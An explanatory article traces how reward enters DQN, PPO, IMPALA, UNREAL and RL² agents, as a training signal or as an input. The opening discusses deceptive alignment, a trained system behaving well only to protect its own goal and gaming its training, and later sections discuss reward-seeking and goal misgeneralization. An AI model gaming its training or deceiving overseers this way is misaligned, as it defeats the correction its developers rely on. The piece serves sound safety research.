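# Reward as an input and reward as a training signal in deep reinforcement learning agents

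## Where did reward go in a DQN or PPO agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using a number called the reward to tell good attempts from bad ones. A learning algorithm adjusts the program so that behaviour with high reward becomes more frequent. In deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of internal numbers called weights. Two well-known examples are the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind researchers used in 2013 to train networks to play Atari video games, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017.

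In standard DQN and PPO agents, the learning algorithm uses reward to change the weights, but the network that chooses the actions never sees the reward. Descriptions of these algorithms usually have the agent "receiving" reward, which can wrongly suggest that the network gets it as an input. Some other agents do work that way, such as RL², whose network takes in its last reward at every step.

Safety researchers care about the difference between reward as an input and reward as a training signal because they worry that a system might game its own training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a trained system that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well during training only to protect that goal. They call this deceptive alignment. One of several conditions they propose for it is that the system "must be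 able to model the fact that it is being selected" for some objective and must have some idea of what that objective is. The system needs a model of this selection pressure, but it need not know about the learning algorithm itself. An agent can therefore game its training only if it has some grasp that it is being trained, and a running record of its own rewards looks like an obvious source of that knowledge. Following a single reward through the code shows whether a DQN or PPO network has such a record.

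### One game and its vocabulary

In the Atari game Breakout, a ball bounces between a paddle at the bottom of the screen and a wall of bricks near the top. The player moves the paddle left and right, scores points for each brick the ball knocks out, and loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle.

The player is the agent and the game is the environment, which in research is usually an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the emulator-based testbed used in most of this work. At each step the testbed gives the agent an observation, by default one screen image 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the agent chooses an action from at most 18 joystick settings. The testbed then returns the next screen and a reward, typically the change in score from one frame to the next. An episode runs from a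 reset to the end of the game.

The agent should maximize the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment onward. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) per step. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. Researchers still judge a finished agent by its undiscounted score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers train on the discounted sum because agents generally play better that way in practice.

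A policy is a function that maps the agent's observations to an action, or to a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network or, in DQN, a simple rule applied to a network's output. The network's weights determine how the policy maps observations to actions. Training changes the weights, and researchers usually freeze them afterward.

Modern software keeps observation and reward separate. In Gymnasium, a standard library of environments, the function `step()` takes an action and returns five values, according to the *Env* documentation: the next observation, the reward, two flags for the end of an episode, and a dictionary of diagnostic information. In the documentation's CartPole example, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the observation consists of four numbers for positions and velocities and does not include the reward. The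 programmer decides which of the five values enter the network.

### One reward through DQN

For each legal action *a* in the current situation *s*, a DQN network estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the return the agent can expect if it takes *a* now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the program converts each screen to grey, shrinks it, and crops it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels that roughly covers the playing area. One image does not show which way the ball is moving, so the program stacks the last four. The network's input is therefore only 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values. Some earlier designs also fed the action into the network, which meant running it once for every possible action. Mnih and colleagues chose a design in which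 "only the state representation is an input to the neural network", so that a single run produces the values of all actions. They did this to reduce computation, not to exclude reward.

Reward is missing even from the idealised version of the input. Before cutting the history down to four frames, Mnih and colleagues define the agent's situation as the whole sequence of screens and actions up to the present screen, with no rewards included.

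In the first part of each step, the program plays the game. It feeds the four stacked frames to the network and picks the action with the highest value, except that with some probability it picks at random. That probability falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, so the agent explores widely at first and less later. The emulator carries out the action and returns a new screen and a reward. The program then records the stacked frames before and after the action, the action itself, and the reward in a table called the replay memory. This table, where the reward is first stored, is separate from the network and holds the most recent million frames.

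Learning happens in the second part of the step. The program draws 32 records at random from the table, and for each it computes a target, the number that the network ought to have produced:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here *s′* is the situation after the action. The formula is based on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the game ended at *s′*, the target is just *r*.

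Suppose that the agent moved the paddle left, that the ball broke a brick, and that the record holds *r* = 1. The program feeds the later frames to the network, and the highest of its outputs is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The program also feeds in the earlier frames, and the network's value for "left" comes out at 5.5. That estimate was too low by 5.95 − 5.5 = 0.45. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the square of this error, about 0.20. The weights θ then change by the following rule, as Machado and colleagues write it in slightly different notation:

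$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s', a') - Q(s, a) \Big) \nabla_\theta Q(s, a)$$

The step size α is a small constant. The last factor, the gradient, gives the direction to move each weight to raise the network's value for "left" on those frames. The tilde marks a refinement in DeepMind's 2015 version, which computes the target with a second, less frequently updated copy of the network to make training more stable.

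The networks take only situations as inputs. The reward appears once in the rule, inside the large parentheses, where its only role is to help set the size and sign of the error. If the ball had missed the brick and the later frames had still been worth 5, the target would have been 4.95 and the error −0.55, so the same weights would have moved the opposite way.

The update moves the network's value for "left" on such frames a little closer to 5.95, so the agent will choose "left" a little more often. Nothing in the weights shows that a point arrived. The same record with no reward and a best next value of about 6.01 would have had the same target, 5.95, and would have changed the weights in exactly the same way.

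The reward for a broken brick may also take a long time to have any effect, because the program draws records at random. Each step draws 32 records and adds one, so once the table is full, the program uses each record about 32 times on average before newer ones replace it.

Because point values differ greatly between games, Mnih and colleagues also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. They evaluated the agents on the unmodified games. A brick worth seven points therefore had the same effect on the weights as a brick worth one point, and they accepted that the agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. The network did not have to change, because the reward existed only in the training code.

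The network still learned to collect reward well. In Breakout, it averaged 168 points, compared with 31 for an expert human player and 1.2 for random play.

Published descriptions are often imprecise about where the reward goes. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) states that the DQN network "only processed the pixels and the game score". *Back to Basics* (2018), a comparison of evolution strategies on Atari games, lists both the screen pixels and the reward signal as inputs to the agent. That is defensible if "agent" means the network together with its learning algorithm, which do take in both. The network alone does not receive the reward signal, although many games draw the score on the screen, so the score can be part of the image it processes.

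### The same reward through PPO

DQN estimates values and derives its actions from them. PPO instead trains a policy, or actor, directly. This network outputs a probability for each action, and the program samples an action from these probabilities. PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates V(*s*), the expected return from the current situation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that alternates between a rollout and a learning phase. The policy plays with fixed weights during the rollout, and the algorithm then uses the resulting data to update those weights.

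*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a detailed reconstruction of OpenAI's code, outlines the rollout in a few lines. The program chooses an action with `agent.get_action(obs)`, whose only argument is the observation. The next line calls `envs.step(action)`, which returns the new observation and the reward. The line after that appends the reward to a list named `data`, which the program does not use until the rollout is over. With the usual Atari settings, eight copies of the game run in parallel for 128 steps each, so the program collects 1,024 rewards before any of them has an effect. A reward on the first step cannot influence any of the 127 later choices in the same copy of the game.

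Learning starts with a measure of surprise. For each step the program computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which compares what happened with what the critic had predicted. The numbers from the DQN example fit here unchanged. With a reward of 1, a predicted return of 5 afterwards and 5.5 before, δ = 1 + 4.95 − 5.5 = 0.45, so the step went better than predicted. The advantage estimate Â adds the surprises of later steps, each with less weight than the one before:

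$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the Atari settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, each step multiplies the weight by 0.9405. If the next step had a surprise of −0.2 and the rollout ended there, the advantage of the scoring move would be 0.45 − 0.19 = 0.26. This example uses the simpler case, in which the rollout ends right after the scoring move and the advantage is 0.45.

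A positive advantage means that the action deserves a higher probability. How much higher is the problem that PPO solves. Let ρ stand for the ratio between the action's probability under the new weights and its probability under the old ones, so that ρ = 1 before any change. Schulman and colleagues maximise the average over all steps of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

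where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.1, and let the scoring move have had a probability of 0.25. Raising the probability to 0.275 lifts ρ to 1.1 and the objective from 0.45 to 0.495. At a probability of 0.30 the ratio is 1.2 and the unclipped term is 0.54, but the clipped term is still 0.495 and the formula takes the smaller of the two. There is nothing more to gain from this step, so it stops pushing. The limit works in one direction only. If the advantage were −0.45 and the probability rose to 0.30 anyway, the objective would fall to −0.54 in full, and the update would push the probability back down.

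The clipping keeps one batch of experience from changing the policy too much. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39, worse than random play, without any limit on the policy change.

To finish the learning phase, the program shuffles the 1,024 steps, splits them into four groups, and goes through them several times, adjusting the weights after each group. Then the policy plays another rollout with its new weights.

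By this point the training signal can differ from the reward even in sign, so an agent that knew its reward still could not tell from it which way its weights would change. "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" describes how OpenAI's code rescales the advantages within each group by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the average is 0.6, a scoring move with an advantage of 0.45 ends up below zero, and the update makes that move less likely even though it earned a point.

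PPO has long been used beyond games and robots. It remains a reference method for training large language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO's clipped objective and learned value function.

### Does the critic receive the reward?

In OpenAI's code, as the ICLR Blog Track post presents it, the critic also takes only the observation as input, even though its only job is to predict reward: `value = value_network(observation)`. The program uses the reward to compute the target for the critic's prediction. That target is the advantage plus the old prediction, here 0.45 + 5.5 = 5.95, equal to the DQN target. The critic's loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the target.

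A DQN or PPO agent uses reward the way an image classifier uses labels. During training, a program compares the classifier's guess with the label "cat" and corrects the weights. The label is not part of the picture, and the finished classifier works on pictures without labels. Likewise, the critic predicts return from the screen alone. Suppose two games of Breakout reach the same four frames, but in one of them a bug added ten points of reward on the previous step without changing the screen. The critic's output would be the same in both. The spurious reward could make a difference only after the next update, and it would then change the predictions for both games alike.

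Readers of the forum LessWrong argued over this point in the comments on Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022). Ringer's thesis was that reward selects a model's weights and that the model itself never "sees" it. Instead of a dog trained with biscuits, Ringer described someone who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do, and kills the others. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog ever got a biscuit.

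One commenter agreed with the core of this but thought it held only for the simplest algorithms. The commenter argued that part of the agent does see the reward in methods such as PPO, where a value function is updated directly from rewards, and in Q-learning, where the value function is the whole system. Ringer replied that adding a critic doesn't change what the policy network does. It still maps observations to actions, and the advantage is used only later, when the weights are updated. Ringer was less sure about Q-learning and systems that plan ahead, and conceded that the Decision Transformer, a network that takes a reward figure as one of its inputs, does get reward. The commenter then clarified that the value function "sees" rewards in the sense that they directly supervise its training, which left little disagreement. A classifier sees its labels in the same sense, so "sees" used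 this way doesn't specify what information a network has when it acts.

A second objection in the same thread is stronger. Programmers often let the actor and the critic share most of their weights, so the critic's errors, which come from reward, also change the network the actor uses. The objector concluded that the actor gets all the information about reward that it needs for practical purposes. The premise holds in the standard PPO setup for Atari, where a single network condenses the screen into 512 numbers and computes both the action probabilities and the predicted return from them. Whatever the network has learned about which screens lead to points is available to the policy. The link is more direct in DQN, which picks the action with the highest predicted return.

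So these networks can hold a great deal of information about how much reward tends to follow a given kind of screen. They learn this over past updates and compute it afresh from each screen, and it does not include whether a reward has just arrived. PPO's actor and critic also don't have to share a network. The code gives them separate networks for robotics tasks, and "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" reports that separate networks did clearly better in simple control tasks. When the networks are separate, the critic influences the actor only through the advantage, which is a training signal.

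Another commenter defended the comparison of reward to a dog biscuit. The dog's brain never receives the biscuit either, but signals from the tongue and nose set off chemical changes that rewire it, much as an update changes a network. This fairly corrects Ringer's breeding story, in which each dog stays the same, because DQN and PPO repeatedly change one network. But the dog also tastes the biscuit and can remember it a minute later, and the commenter acknowledged that networks generally lack such memories. Reward is therefore both an input and a training signal for the dog, but only a training signal for a DQN or PPO network.

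### Deleting the reward

Because of this wiring, a trained DQN or PPO agent with frozen weights will play exactly the same if someone makes the reward always zero or removes the variable. Anyone can check this during evaluation, when researchers commonly freeze the weights. In the original Atari benchmark, for example, Bellemare and colleagues let each agent learn for 5,000 episodes and then measured its score over 500 more with learning switched off.

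The agent's action depends on the observation, the weights, and any random numbers the program draws. The weights no longer change, and the reward was never part of the observation. Given the same starting conditions and random numbers, the agent therefore makes the same moves throughout the game with or without the reward. Removing the reward affects only the researchers, who lose their measurement of the score. Adding a memory to the network would not change this, because a memory can retain only what entered the network.

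If the reward were deleted during training, however, the target for "left" in the DQN example would drop from 5.95 to 4.95. Every other target would also lose its reward, leaving only the network's own estimate for the next frame, discounted by 1 per cent, or zero at the end of a game. Over time the estimates would shrink towards zero, and so would the differences between those for good and bad moves. The deletion would affect behaviour only through weight updates, so a PPO policy in the middle of a rollout would stay the same until the rollout ended.

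Switching off the reward while the weights are frozen tests whether an agent uses a reward input. If behaviour changes, the reward must be reaching the network by some route, which remains to be found. Otherwise, the network either receives no reward or ignores it, and this test alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Two meanings of "RL agent"

Some of the confusion about reward comes from the phrase "RL agent", which has two meanings. Wei Dai pointed this out in a comment on Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, which proposed, among other experiments, giving an agent its previous reward as part of its observation and then altering the observed reward at test time. Dai noted that "RL agent" sometimes means a policy produced by a reinforcement learning algorithm, as it did in Hubinger's proposal. At other times it means an agent that maximises its expected reward and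 receives that reward as an input. The standard example of the second kind is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by a formula rather than produced by training. An agent of one kind need not be of the other, and Dai suggested calling them "RL-trained agent" and "reward-maximizing agent".

Hubinger answered that "RL agent" should always mean an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Hubinger thought the other usage was confused because it seemed to assume that reinforcement learning produces an agent that tries to maximise its reward, which it doesn't necessarily do. Dai didn't think the usage was just a mistake, since "RL agent" had originally meant something like an agent designed to solve a reinforcement learning problem, and a web search still turned up many pages on which the goal of "our RL agent" was to maximise cumulative reward. Dai thought this might be harmless in work on making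 systems more capable but was very confusing in work on safety.

Dai has the better case on the history. Mnih and colleagues state that the goal of their agent is to choose actions so as to maximise future rewards, and a few pages later they describe a network that does not receive reward as an input. The second meaning is still current. In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx defines an ideal RL agent as one that maximises the expected discounted sum of reward. This is unobjectionable as a definition of the problem, but it is a mistake to carry it over to the trained network and conclude that the network must seek reward because reinforcement learning produced it.

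Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. Ringer's explanation is that the reward had strengthened "move towards the coin" and "always move to the right" equally, because both led to the same behavior in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the same agent as a famous case of the right output for the wrong reason. It is an RL agent in Hubinger's sense, but on the altered levels it passed up the reward that had shaped it in training.

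Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) reserves "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. By that definition, whether an agent is a reward optimizer depends on how it behaves, and knowing which algorithm trained it isn't enough to tell. Turner's *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* recommends calling the trained system a "policy", because "agent" already suggests something with goals.

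Dai's comment also contained a conjecture that makes sense only if the two meanings are distinguished. Dai wrote that an RL-trained agent seems less likely to become a reward-maximiser if it has no direct access to its step-by-step rewards during training. Standard DQN and PPO agents have no such access.

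## Did any game-playing agents see their reward after all?

Some agents did see their reward, in two ways. Many Atari games display the score on the screen, so the network's input image can show that a reward has arrived. Several agents with memory also received their last reward as an ordinary input, though they weren't described as meta-learners.

### The score in the picture

Atari reward is usually the change in score, so a network that receives four consecutive frames with the score visible could detect a newly scored point by comparing the frames, even though the reward variable itself stays in the training code.

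How much of the on-screen score the agent sees depends on how the program prepares the image. The 2013 DQN program cropped the screen to roughly the playing area, which can cut off a score near the edge. DeepMind's 2015 version shrinks the whole screen to 84 by 84 pixels, so the digits are blurry but remain in the image. The displayed score also rises by a brick's full point value, while the reward used to update the weights is clipped.

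An agent can also get the score without seeing the screen. Bellemare and colleagues tested an agent, a much simpler learner than DQN, that took in the console's entire working memory of 1,024 bits, where a game keeps its score along with everything else. To their surprise, it did not outperform the agents that used the screen. It scored 44 in Boxing, against 16 for the best screen-based agent, but only 304 in Zaxxon, against 3,365. Having the exact score in the input doesn't guarantee that an agent can use it.

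The deletion test still works when the score is on screen, because the emulator keeps drawing the score after the reward variable is deleted. Changing the displayed digits is a different test, and it can change how the agent plays.

### Changing the score in Amidar

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran that second test on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player tries to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. They trained their agent with A2C, an actor-critic method that, like PPO, uses reward only to compute weight updates. They then made saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most influence the network's output. The yellow figure the agent controls was almost always salient. Surprisingly, the displayed score was often just as salient throughout the episode.

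Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with higher reward, or it might have built something like a lookup table from scores to actions. A lookup table could work because Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same events. If the agent has settled into one good route, then whenever the display shows 57, it is at the same junction with the enemies in the same places, and the score is enough to determine that it should turn up. The agent would then be using the score to identify its position, and a step counter on the screen would work just as well.

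To test how the score affected play, they used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the state of the game directly. They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- they reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- they replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- they fixed it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game;
- they started it at 3,000 and subtracted between 1 and 20 points at every step.

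The results for each condition are averages over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps of an episode. If the agent died early, its last reward was carried forward to step 1,000.

All four changes altered how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. Atrey and colleagues identify the resets and the random numbers, which both put the scores out of order, as the changes that degraded play. This fits the position-marker explanation, because an agent whose display drops to 0 halfway round its route gets the cue for the start of the game.

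The lookup-table explanation doesn't fit perfectly. A strict lookup table should also fail when the score is fixed, since the agent would get the same cue at every step, and at 3,000, which is far too high for the opening of a game. The network probably combined the score with the rest of the picture. Resets and random jumps may have done more harm because they produced sequences of frames unlike anything in training.

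None of this shows that the agent was pursuing the score. Testing that would require letting the agent choose between raising the displayed number and covering the board. The agent had no such choice in this experiment, because the altered score did not depend on its actions. If the agent were trying to raise the score, one might also expect a steadily falling score to disrupt it most, but that was not one of the two changes Atrey and colleagues single out.

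The saliency maps could not distinguish between these possibilities. The score stayed about as salient under all four changes as in normal play, although the agent's results differed. With one of the three mapping methods, the correlation between the change in salience and the change in reward ranged from only 0.04 to 0.27. This weakens much earlier evidence. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that relied on such maps, and only 3 had further experimental support.

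Three of the 46 claims mention the score. Zahavy and co-authors noted that an agent that clears the first screen in Breakout gets a second one that differs only in the score. They argued from saliency maps that DQN based its value estimates on the score pixels, and suggested training an agent without those pixels. Mott and co-authors built an agent with an attention mechanism and observed that it often attended to the score, which they called an important factor in calculating the value function. That would make sense for a network that estimates future reward, because the score shows how far the game has progressed and so how much reward is left to collect. In Pac-Man, they found that a baseline agent focused more on the score than their attention agent did.

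### Removing the score

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, came close to running the experiment that Zahavy and co-authors had suggested, though their main goal was different. They studied reward models, networks that predict reward from observations, which researchers train when they can't write the reward as a formula. Michaud and colleagues used Atari games, where the true reward is available, and trained each model to reproduce it on recorded play by an expert policy. The model received the four stacked frames that followed a move and had to output the reward for that move. To find out what a model relied on, they blurred one region of the picture at a time and measured how much the prediction changed.

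In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display was the region that mattered most consistently. The model only had to detect whether the score pixels had changed, without reading the digits. In Breakout, the position of the ball mattered most, because the score display updates one step after the reward and so has not yet changed when the model makes its prediction. Seaquest updates its display in the same step as the reward. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

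These were reward models, not agents. Because a reward model is trained to output the latest reward, a printed record of that reward is an obvious shortcut. A policy is instead trained to choose actions that bring reward later, and the last change in score may have little bearing on those actions. The Seaquest result does show that a network of this kind can extract the reward from the picture. Breakout's delay would not hide the reward from an agent either, since the updated score appears in the next frame the agent receives.

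Michaud and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the true reward for 10 million steps, with and without the score on the screen. In Breakout the return was 360.3 with the score and 258.5 without it, a drop of 28 per cent. In Seaquest it fell from 1,746 to 934, or 47 per cent. Only the picture differed between the two versions, so the displayed score seems to have helped these agents play. But each result is a single figure with no measure of spread, and results in reinforcement learning often vary widely between runs. Even if the effect is real, an agent could use the score to track its progress without treating it as reward.

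Researchers who want to hide the reward from an agent have to do so deliberately. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine games without giving them the game's reward. The agents learned from recordings of expert play and from a reward model trained on judgments about which of two short clips was better. In most of the experiments, a program with access to the true game reward made these judgments in place of a human. A reward model could have matched them by detecting changes in the score, and would then have learned very little about the game. Ibarz and colleagues therefore covered the score in black so that no network could work out the reward from the display. They also withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of an episode. Two years later, Michaud and colleagues recommended removing the score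 whenever researchers test reward learning on Atari.

### Agents that receive their last reward

The programmer can also add the last reward directly to the network's inputs. This is most useful in a recurrent network, usually one with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer. An LSTM carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so it can retain a reward from many steps ago.

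In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) gave a clear reason for including reward in an agent's input. Their agents navigated three-dimensional mazes, which they saw only in first person. An apple was worth 1 point, a strawberry 2 and the goal 10. After reaching the goal, the agent reappeared elsewhere in the maze and had to find its way back as many times as it could before time ran out. In some mazes the goal moved between episodes but not within them, so the agent had to find it once and then remember where it was.

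The simplest recurrent agent received only the image and had one LSTM layer. The more elaborate "Nav" agent had two LSTM layers. The first received the processed image and the last reward, and the second also received the agent's velocity and last action. Mirowski and colleagues suggested that the first layer could link rewards to what the agent had seen and pass the result to the second, which determines the action. For example, an agent that earned 10 points in a corner with a red painting could use that association for the rest of the episode, with no change to its weights.

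They did not test the reward input alone. The Nav agent differed from the simple one in its reward, action and velocity inputs and its second layer. The second and third columns below compare the two agents, which shows the combined effect of these differences. The figures are the area under the learning curve, averaged over the five best of 64 training runs. The area is larger when an agent learns faster or reaches higher scores.

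| Maze | Image only, one LSTM layer | Nav agent: adds last reward, last action, velocity and a second LSTM layer | Nav agent that also learns to predict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-shaped maze, goal moves between episodes | 112.4 | 143.3 | 128.2 |
| Small maze, fixed goal | 44.3 | 60.1 | 86.9 |
| Large maze, fixed goal | 46.0 | 59.9 | 100.6 |
| Small maze, goal moves between episodes | 46.6 | 45.5 | 54.4 |
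| Large maze, goal moves between episodes | 37.5 | 37.0 | 68.3 |

The package brought gains of 27 to 36 per cent in three mazes and none in the other two. Those two were ordinary mazes with a moving goal, where remembering the location of the reward should have helped most, so the reward input can hardly have been decisive there.

An agent could also find its way back to the goal without seeing its reward. In the I-shaped maze, the best image-only agent took 15.3 seconds on average to find the goal for the first time and 3.2 seconds for each later visit, so it evidently remembered the goal from the images alone. The best Nav agent, which also learned to predict how far away objects were, took 8.8 and 2.5 seconds.

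There is some indirect evidence of what the first layer did. Mirowski and colleagues plotted the hidden state that controlled the agent's actions in the I-shaped maze, where the goal could be in any of four places. The image-only agent had a separate cluster for each place. A Nav agent had only two, because the same sequence of turns leads to diagonally opposite arms. The information about which arm currently held the goal seemed to come from the first LSTM layer, which received the reward. But that layer also received the image, so the plot cannot show which of the two inputs it relied on.

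The last column of the table comes from an idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016), which introduced an agent called UNREAL. During training, part of the network receives three recent frames and has to predict whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Because rewards are rare in many games, the program picks the examples so that half end in a reward. The agent never uses the predictions to choose its actions. They serve only to make the network's internal description of the image more useful. Reward is therefore a label, as it is when training a reward model. Learning to predict reward improved on the Nav agent's results in four of the five mazes, by up to 85 per cent in the large maze with a moving goal.

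UNREAL also received reward as an input. According to the appendix on implementation details, the LSTM in every agent took in the processed image, the last action and the current reward. This applied to 13 three-dimensional levels and 57 Atari games, so an agent that played Breakout did receive its reward. Volodymyr Mnih, the first author of the 2013 DQN paper, was one of UNREAL's three joint first authors. The DQN paper defined the agent's situation as a sequence of screens and actions, while the UNREAL paper's definition includes past rewards.

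Jaderberg and colleagues treated the reward input as routine and did not test the agent without it. The baseline agent had the same input, so the input cannot explain why UNREAL reached 87 per cent of expert human performance on the three-dimensional levels while the baseline reached only 54 per cent. That improvement came from reward prediction and the other added training tasks.

IMPALA (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), a system for training agents on many machines at once, used an LSTM on three-dimensional tasks. The code of RLgraph, an open-source reimplementation, converts the previous reward to a decimal number so that it can join the other inputs to such a network. On Atari, Espeholt and colleagues left out the LSTM and stacked four frames, much as DQN does.

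IMPALA also shows that an agent can receive its reward without receiving the number that trains it. On 30 three-dimensional tasks, Espeholt and colleagues applied a formula to each reward that enlarged gains and shrank losses. A reward of 1 became about 3.8 and a reward of −1 became about −0.23 before either affected the weights.

Two later DeepMind agents for Atari kept the reward input. R2D2 (2019) combined an LSTM with DQN-style learning and gave the LSTM the last reward and action. Agent57 (2020), which built on R2D2, was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games. It received two past rewards, one from the game and one that the program generates to encourage the agent to explore unfamiliar situations.

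The deletion test can give a different result for recurrent agents like these, because their LSTMs receive the reward as an input. Setting it to zero after training may change how they play, even though the weights are frozen. Neither Mirowski and colleagues nor Jaderberg and colleagues report trying this, so their results don't show how much a trained agent relied on the reward it received.

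## How does an RL² agent use reward as an input?

RL² trains a network on many related tasks until it can learn a new task from the rewards it receives, while its weights stay frozen. Researchers have tested how much such a network relies on its reward input by removing that input and by comparing the network with players that use every reward optimally.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) designed RL² to make agents learn faster. At the time, a deep reinforcement learning agent needed nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master one Atari game, while a human player needed about two hours. Duan and colleagues blamed this gap on the agents' lack of prior knowledge, since each one starts from scratch. In RL², a slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains a recurrent network to act as a fast reinforcement learning algorithm itself, hence the name. This approach is now called meta-reinforcement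 learning.

### What enters the network

The simplest tasks for RL² are bandits, named after slot machines. A bandit has several arms, and each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own probability, which is unknown to the agent. With five arms and ten pulls, the agent has to use some pulls to find a good arm and the rest to collect reward from it.

For each trial, the program draws a new task, here five new probabilities, and the agent plays it for a fixed number of episodes. In a bandit, each pull is an episode. In a maze, each episode in a trial is another attempt at the same maze, starting from the beginning.

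At every step the network receives the current state *s*, the action *a* it has just taken, the reward *r* that followed, and a termination flag *d*, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The action has to accompany the reward because, in a bandit task for example, a reward of 1 is useless without a record of which arm was pulled. The flag lets the network distinguish a reset from an ordinary move. On the first step there is no earlier action or reward, so the program fills in placeholder values.

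Duan and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its computation has this form:

$$h_t = f_\theta\big(h_{t-1},\ (s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1})\big), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The network combines its old hidden state *h* with the four inputs to produce a new hidden state, and the program then samples an action from probabilities that depend on the new state. Because *r* is one of the inputs, it can affect the next action while the weights θ stay the same, whereas the DQN update used *r* to change θ.

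Suppose a trained agent pulls arm 3 and wins. The next input contains "arm 3" and "1", the hidden state changes, and the agent becomes more likely to pull arm 3 again. If the next pull of arm 3 loses, the input after it contains "arm 3" and "0", and that likelihood may drop. After the tenth pull, the program clears the hidden state, which erases the information the agent had gathered about arm 3, and draws five new win probabilities.

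The program keeps the agent's hidden state between the episodes of a trial and resets it when a new trial begins. If it cleared the hidden state after every episode, the agent would not remember a maze it had already explored. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that reset part of the hidden state at each new episode, and found no improvement.

The last ingredient is the objective. Ordinary training maximises the return of an episode, whereas RL² maximises the expected discounted reward of the whole trial:

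$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here *t* counts all *N* steps of the trial, across its episodes, and the average is over both the tasks and the randomness within each task. In one experiment, the agent had to find a target in a maze, earning 1 point for reaching it and losing 0.04 at every step. Its best plan is to search the maze efficiently in the first episode and walk straight to the target in later ones. An objective that stopped at the end of the first episode would not reward the agent for remembering where the target was.

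Duan and colleagues optimised this objective with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far one update can move the policy. The agent receives each reward as an input during the trial, and TRPO, like PPO, later uses the same reward as a training signal to update the weights.

### Inner and outer learning

These two uses of reward correspond to two kinds of learning. Outer learning slowly changes the weights during training, and its effects last. Inner learning changes only the hidden state while the agent acts, and its effects disappear when the trial ends.

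Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, presented nearly the same design as RL² in the same year and tested inner learning on its own. Their agent was an LSTM trained with A2C, and in the bandit experiments it received its last reward, its last action and the current step number. They use "episode" for what Duan and colleagues call a trial, and the terms here follow Duan.

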